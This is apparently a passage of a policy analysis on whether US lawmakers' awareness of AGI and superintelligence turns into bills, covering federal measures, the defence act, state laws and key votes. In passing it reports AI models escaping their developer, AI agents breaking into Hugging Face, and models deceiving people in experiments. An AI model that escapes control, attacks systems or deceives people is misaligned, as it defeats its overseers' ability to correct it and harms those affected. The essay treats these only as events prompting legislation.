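Baumgartner and Jones's theory is the hardest to test this early. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the two years after the Covid pandemic began to recede and a mob attacked the Capitol. The infrastructure law came ten months after the attack and the semiconductor law nineteen months after. Three months without a law after Coxon's warning are therefore weak evidence that none is coming.

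### What members have put into bills

Legislators writing a bill have to make decisions they can avoid in a speech, such as who has to do what and what happens if they refuse. The table lists the main federal measures that name AGI or superintelligence, and two that address similar dangers but do not appear to define either term.

| Measure | Sponsors and known cosponsors | Definition | Main duty | Stage by early December 2026 |
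|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi (D) | No published text | AGI must be aligned with human values and obey laws that apply to people | Announced June 2025; apparently never introduced |
| S. 2604 | Rounds (R); one Democrat | AGI: the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | Pentagon sets up a committee on AGI | Not passed itself; a changed version is in the defence act |
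| Defence act for 2026, section 1535 | Part of the annual defence bill | Names AGI without defining it | Pentagon committee plans for advanced AI and reports to Congress | Law since 18 December 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R); Blumenthal (D), Blackburn (R) | Superintelligence: human-level, independent and able to evade control | Developers submit advanced systems for federal testing | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
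| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Apparently neither term | Large developers keep the ability to shut models down, and do so when ordered | Introduced July 2026 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Sponsor's announcement names superintelligent AI | Monitoring of how well AI systems can do AI research | Introduced summer 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Superintelligence: exceeds human cognition, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban, plus a pause on advanced AI | Unveiled 23 September 2026, then without a bill number |
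| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), Thune (R) | No published text | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Talks stalled in late September |

Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act while he was running for the Senate. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, urged readers to send letters, meet members and suggest ideas for the text. One reader replied that, without a text, nobody could tell whether the law would be any good. Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have introduced the bill since. Transformer reported that in the week he announced the Act, he and Representative John Moolenaar, the select committee's Republican chair, did introduce a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese AI models.

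The contrast could mean that he cared more about China, but a ban on buying certain products is also much easier to write than a law requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. The drafters of such a law would have to decide whose values count and how an inspector could check compliance. The missing bill is evidence that he had not worked out a policy when he announced one, but weaker evidence about whether he was worried.

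Bills can also show attention to a subject that doesn't appear in quotes. The quotes from Rounds and Hawley in the January 2026 study did not mention human-level AI, although both senators had already introduced bills that defined AGI or superintelligence. Rounds's bill, *S. 2604* (2025), came six months before the study, and AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) lists one Democratic cosponsor. Aides and lawyers do much of the drafting, so a good definition doesn't prove that the senator could explain it, but it does show that the senator's office gave the subject more attention than a one-sentence remark requires.

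The opposite mistake is to count every bill that mentions superintelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a bill to halt the building of AI data centres quotes a public call "for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", but its own rule applies to buildings, including those that draw more than 20 megawatts and use liquid cooling. A shortage of data centres might slow work on superintelligence, but someone who cared only about electricity costs could also support the bill.

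Sherman described the danger more precisely in an amendment he drafted in June 2026. It would have declared that the government should work with AI companies on research to control systems' ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or their own goals. The amendment was a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. Its wording shows how he thinks about the problem, but supporting it would have required almost nothing of his colleagues.

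Lieu and Moran's bill has more force and does not rely on a theory of intelligence. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to shut down, suspend or slow a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation. Revenue is easy to check, but the bill would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

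### Two definitions of superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. Two are the ability to work independently for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives and the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the other as the potential for a system to modify itself to circumvent human control.

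This is an odd definition of superintelligence. It excludes an AI vastly more intelligent than any person if that AI can't modify itself, but includes one that only equals people if it can work alone and escape control. The senators have in effect defined an AGI that people might not be able to control. That is a sensible target for a safety law, and the phrase about easy modification would stop a company from avoiding the definition by leaving out one component until after the test.

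They also avoided making the main duty depend on this definition, evidently after considering how an official would apply the law. Developers of an "advanced" system would have to take part in testing, and the version published by the U.S. Congress defines "advanced" as trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies can count operations without settling whether a system matches people in most domains, which experts could argue about for years. The threshold will miss capable models that need less computing power, but the Secretary of Energy could propose a new one. Under the bill's penalty clause, violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

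Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could think at least as well as people across "a broad range" of tasks. Much of its wording is identical to Hawley and Blumenthal's, which suggests that the drafters borrowed it or used the same source. But they replaced "most" with "a broad range", and they covered systems with this one characteristic even if they lacked independence or self-modification.

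Those changes matter because the definition determines what the law would permanently ban. A system that only matches people is AGI, not superintelligence. Read literally, the summary could have required the new federal agency to supervise the destruction of OpenAI's Astra, a possible AGI released the same day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also issued that day, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

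When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it defined superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Either the drafters corrected the text over the next twenty days or the news report simplified it. If they corrected it, they were willing to learn, but they had announced prison terms of up to 20 years before they settled the definition of the crime.

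Another part of the bill reflects more thought. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. Testers could look for these warning signs early. Waiting to ban a system until it could disempower humanity would be useless, because the system might prevent enforcement. But models have already deceived people in experiments, so a strict regulator might apply the rule to ordinary products. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants federal safety laws, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, calling for "a more measured approach".

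Sanders was also addressing voters. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now", he told reporters (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A bill with little chance in a Republican Congress can serve as a platform for future candidates, which is what Mayhew calls position-taking. Its sponsors may be sincere, but introducing it is weaker evidence of their views than it would be if they had expected the bill to pass and expected to answer for the results.

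### How AGI got into federal law

Congress has passed at least one law that mentions AGI, but few members needed to know that it did. Section 1535 of the 2026 annual defence act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal law-making on AI since ChatGPT's release has been done through this yearly bill. The 2026 act is 1,259 pages long, so we can't infer a member's view of AGI from a vote for it.

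Section 1535 of the defence act closely follows Rounds's S. 2604. Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI in one sentence. Congress gave the committee a vaguer name and, as Kraus points out, dropped the definition that an earlier version of the act had contained. The section still requires officials to analyse both the technologies that could lead to AGI and rivals' efforts to build it. Without a definition, the committee could reasonably report either that AGI is decades away or that it already exists.

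Other changes made the text more careful. Rounds had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" and for ways to pay for AGI, such as loans and purchase commitments. The final section omits the list of financing methods and adds a duty to plan for reducing risks, along with a question about how people could override an AI system through technical or other controls. Whoever revised the text knew enough to ask about control, although the final version lacks the definition.

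Outside groups helped shape the act. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists section 1535 as one of the five. The group also says it helped keep a neighbouring section, on testing the Pentagon's AI systems, in the final text when the two chambers negotiated it. Lobbying can therefore supply awareness that members lack, and a few informed, well-placed people may be enough to get a modest provision into a must-pass bill.

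The provision's effect then depends on how the executive branch implements it. Kraus quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who accept that could comply fully with the law and still spend most of their effort on adopting AI faster. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and its unclassified part has to be public.

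### Two lopsided votes

The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed it as the only one enacted. Burlison, whom the January study counted among the members who took AGI seriously, cast one of the two votes against the act.

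Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the Senate version of the Take It Down Act. The same two senators passed a bill on fake images and then stalled on catastrophic risk, so their skill and willingness to work together can't explain the difference. The act offered a narrow remedy for identifiable victims, had the support of the first lady and large technology companies, and didn't require senators to choose between federal and state rules. Supporters of a bill on catastrophic risk have to persuade people about harm that hasn't happened yet, and the bill would restrict what the companies value most. It would be harder to pass even if members knew as much about AGI as they do about fake images.

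The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws is easier to misread. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. Technology companies lobbied hard to keep the ban, and Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, promised a seven-figure advertising campaign. Hawley, Blackburn and other Republicans asked Thune to remove the ban. Cruz negotiated a shorter one with Blackburn, but she withdrew, and on 1 July the Senate voted to strike the ban from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

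The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban had different reasons, and not all of them had concluded that states should regulate AI. Cruz, who had led the effort to save the ban, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Others wanted to protect children, musicians or the powers of their states, and none of these aims requires a view about superintelligence. The result does count against a crude version of the lobbying theory, because a rich industry spent heavily and lost almost every vote.

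But the industry's proposal soon came back. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and the Senate negotiators included preemption in September. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that the dispute over preemption is holding up safety rules that members could otherwise agree on. He works for the Alliance for Secure AI and wants a law soon, so he has reason to treat preemption as a distraction. But preemption may be the main reason for companies that face several state laws to accept a federal one.

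### Recommendations in Washington, laws in the states

The House task force that Lieu and Obernolte led in 2024 is a good test of whether educating members leads to law. Its 24 members, half from each party, spent most of that year hearing from experts and produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations. In April 2026 the co-chairs put some of the recommendations into a bill, the American Leadership in AI Act (PYMNTS, *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill*, 2026). That August, The Center Square reported that no federal framework for AI had got out of committee in either chamber, and that leaders of both parties had shown little enthusiasm for the bipartisan draft released in June.

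The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for one part of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan therefore kept working after the leaders' cool response by trying to pass a smaller piece, which has not yet become law. A member with a settled view and little power over the timetable might do the same.

Several states acted in the meantime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so the law covers loss of control without requiring a definition of AGI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report critical safety incidents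 within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so they did not need the other party's votes. These laws also raised no preemption dispute, since a state cannot override its neighbours' laws. State legislators may have understood advanced AI better than members of Congress, but party control and the lack of a preemption dispute are a simpler explanation.

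California's record also suggests that a bill's content mattered more than how much legislators knew. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In 2026 he signed laws on independent assessments and a register of AI auditors, but LaCasse notes that neither requires a kill switch. Legislators had been willing to go further in 2024, but the governor decided what became law.

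### Taking AGI seriously and wanting to build it first

Members who become more aware of AGI may want to speed it up. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's leading recommendation to Congress was a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Few members of Congress were making such strong claims at the time, and the commissioners would have scored very high on a scale of how seriously people take AGI.

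Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, told Axios that the government could carry it out through contracts with AI companies, as it had worked with industry to reach the moon. When the interviewer asked about people losing control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront but said he would rather the American government had "this capability" than the Chinese government. He was assuming that some government would be in control, which was what the interviewer had questioned. He had good reasons for wanting to beat China, but his answer about losing control, a danger for both countries, was much less complete.

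President Trump made a similar case at the United Nations in September 2026, the same week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said, according to Roll Call. He also proposed dropping the word "artificial", because it "makes it sound fake". Khanna responded to the same rivalry by calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

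People who agree that superintelligence is coming can disagree about policy because they differ on whether its builders would keep control of it and whether China would stop if the United States did.

| | China would agree to stop | China would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder would keep control** | Little reason to hurry; ordinary regulation may be enough | Race to build it first |
| **The builder might lose control** | Ban it by treaty | No easy answer: seek inspections, restrict chip exports, prepare to shut systems down |

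Kuiken's recommendation fits the top right corner. The Sanders–Casar bill fits the bottom left because it would make an international ban American policy. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A briefing that only convinces members that AGI is near could push them towards either policy. The briefer also has to address control and China's likely behaviour, and experts know much less about how China will behave than about how models behave in tests.

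### Does talk predict work?

In *The Legislative Legacy of Congressional Campaigns* (2011), the political scientist Tracy Sulkin compared the issues in winning candidates' television advertisements with the bills they later introduced and cosponsored. Candidates who had advertised on an issue generally did more work on it in office. Campaign talk therefore gives some indication of what legislators will work on, even if much of it is vague.

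Applying this to AI requires some caution. Sulkin measured members' activity on an issue, so a candidate who warned about AI and then sponsored a bill to build data centres faster could count as following through. Sulkin also studied familiar issues, such as education and health, on which members had many existing proposals to choose from, while a new member who campaigned against superintelligence would find only a handful.

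At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi made the most explicit promise but apparently did not introduce the bill. Moran promised nothing about AGI but explained how AI systems come to follow rules that no programmer wrote, and thirteen months later he was co-sponsoring the kill-switch bill. Two members can't establish a pattern, but their records suggest that researchers should score explanations and promises separately when testing which predicts later work.

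Whether politicians keep a promise also depends on how much power they have. Thomson, Royed and colleagues examined more than 20,000 election pledges in twelve countries for *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), and found that parties governing alone kept more of them than parties that had to share power. Democrats will run the House from January under a president of the other party, which is an especially awkward way to share power. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI law will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes this as pressure towards a modest law. If Congress passes a modest law, its modesty will partly reflect the president's views,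 so it will be a poor guide to what its sponsors believed.

### Awareness, incidents and public opinion

Awareness came before action in at least some cases. Rounds introduced his AGI bill in July 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs two months later. Blumenthal had been holding hearings on the subject since 2023. Both bills came about a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before voters made AI a campaign issue, so neither prompted them.

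Incidents had a clearer influence on later bills. Lieu and Moran introduced the kill-switch bill soon after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. Rep. George Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, cites the same kind of breakout as a reason to monitor systems that do AI research. Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the attack. People can also credit an incident for work that was already under way. LaCasse repeats the account that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks, but Thune had said in July that he was already working on a bill.

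Public opinion may be driving both talk and legislation. One reason Foster gave for supporting a select committee was that AI was "one of the top issues — if not the top issue" that voters raised with him at home. Public opinion can't have created his concern, which is much older, but it may have convinced him that colleagues would now join him.

Working on a bill can also make its sponsor or others more aware of the issue. A week after announcing his ban, Sanders was arranging a closed briefing for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Any senator who learned about loss of control there would have done so because of a bill. The Pentagon committee's report could similarly inform the armed services committees, most of whose members voted on section 1535 as one small part of a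 huge act.

These influences make a simple comparison of aware and unaware members misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 members sit on committees that deal with AI. Half of them are aware of the danger, and 40% sponsor an AI bill, whether or not they are aware. Of the 400 other members, 10% are aware and 10% sponsor a bill, again regardless of awareness. Overall, 24 of the 90 aware members sponsor a bill (27%), compared with 56 of the 410 unaware members (14%). Aware members are about twice as likely to sponsor a bill, although awareness had no effect. The gap arises because a committee seat led some members to learn about AI and also gave them a reason to sponsor bills.

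Comparing members of the same committee would remove that error, but not the error caused by a member's interest in AI, which could lead them to seek the seat, study the subject and write the bill. The 2025 bills remain the best evidence that awareness can lead to action, because the other likely causes were weaker then. They also show the limits of awareness. Rounds's text became law as part of a bill that Congress had to pass, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would impose duties on AI companies, was still in committee fourteen months after they introduced it.
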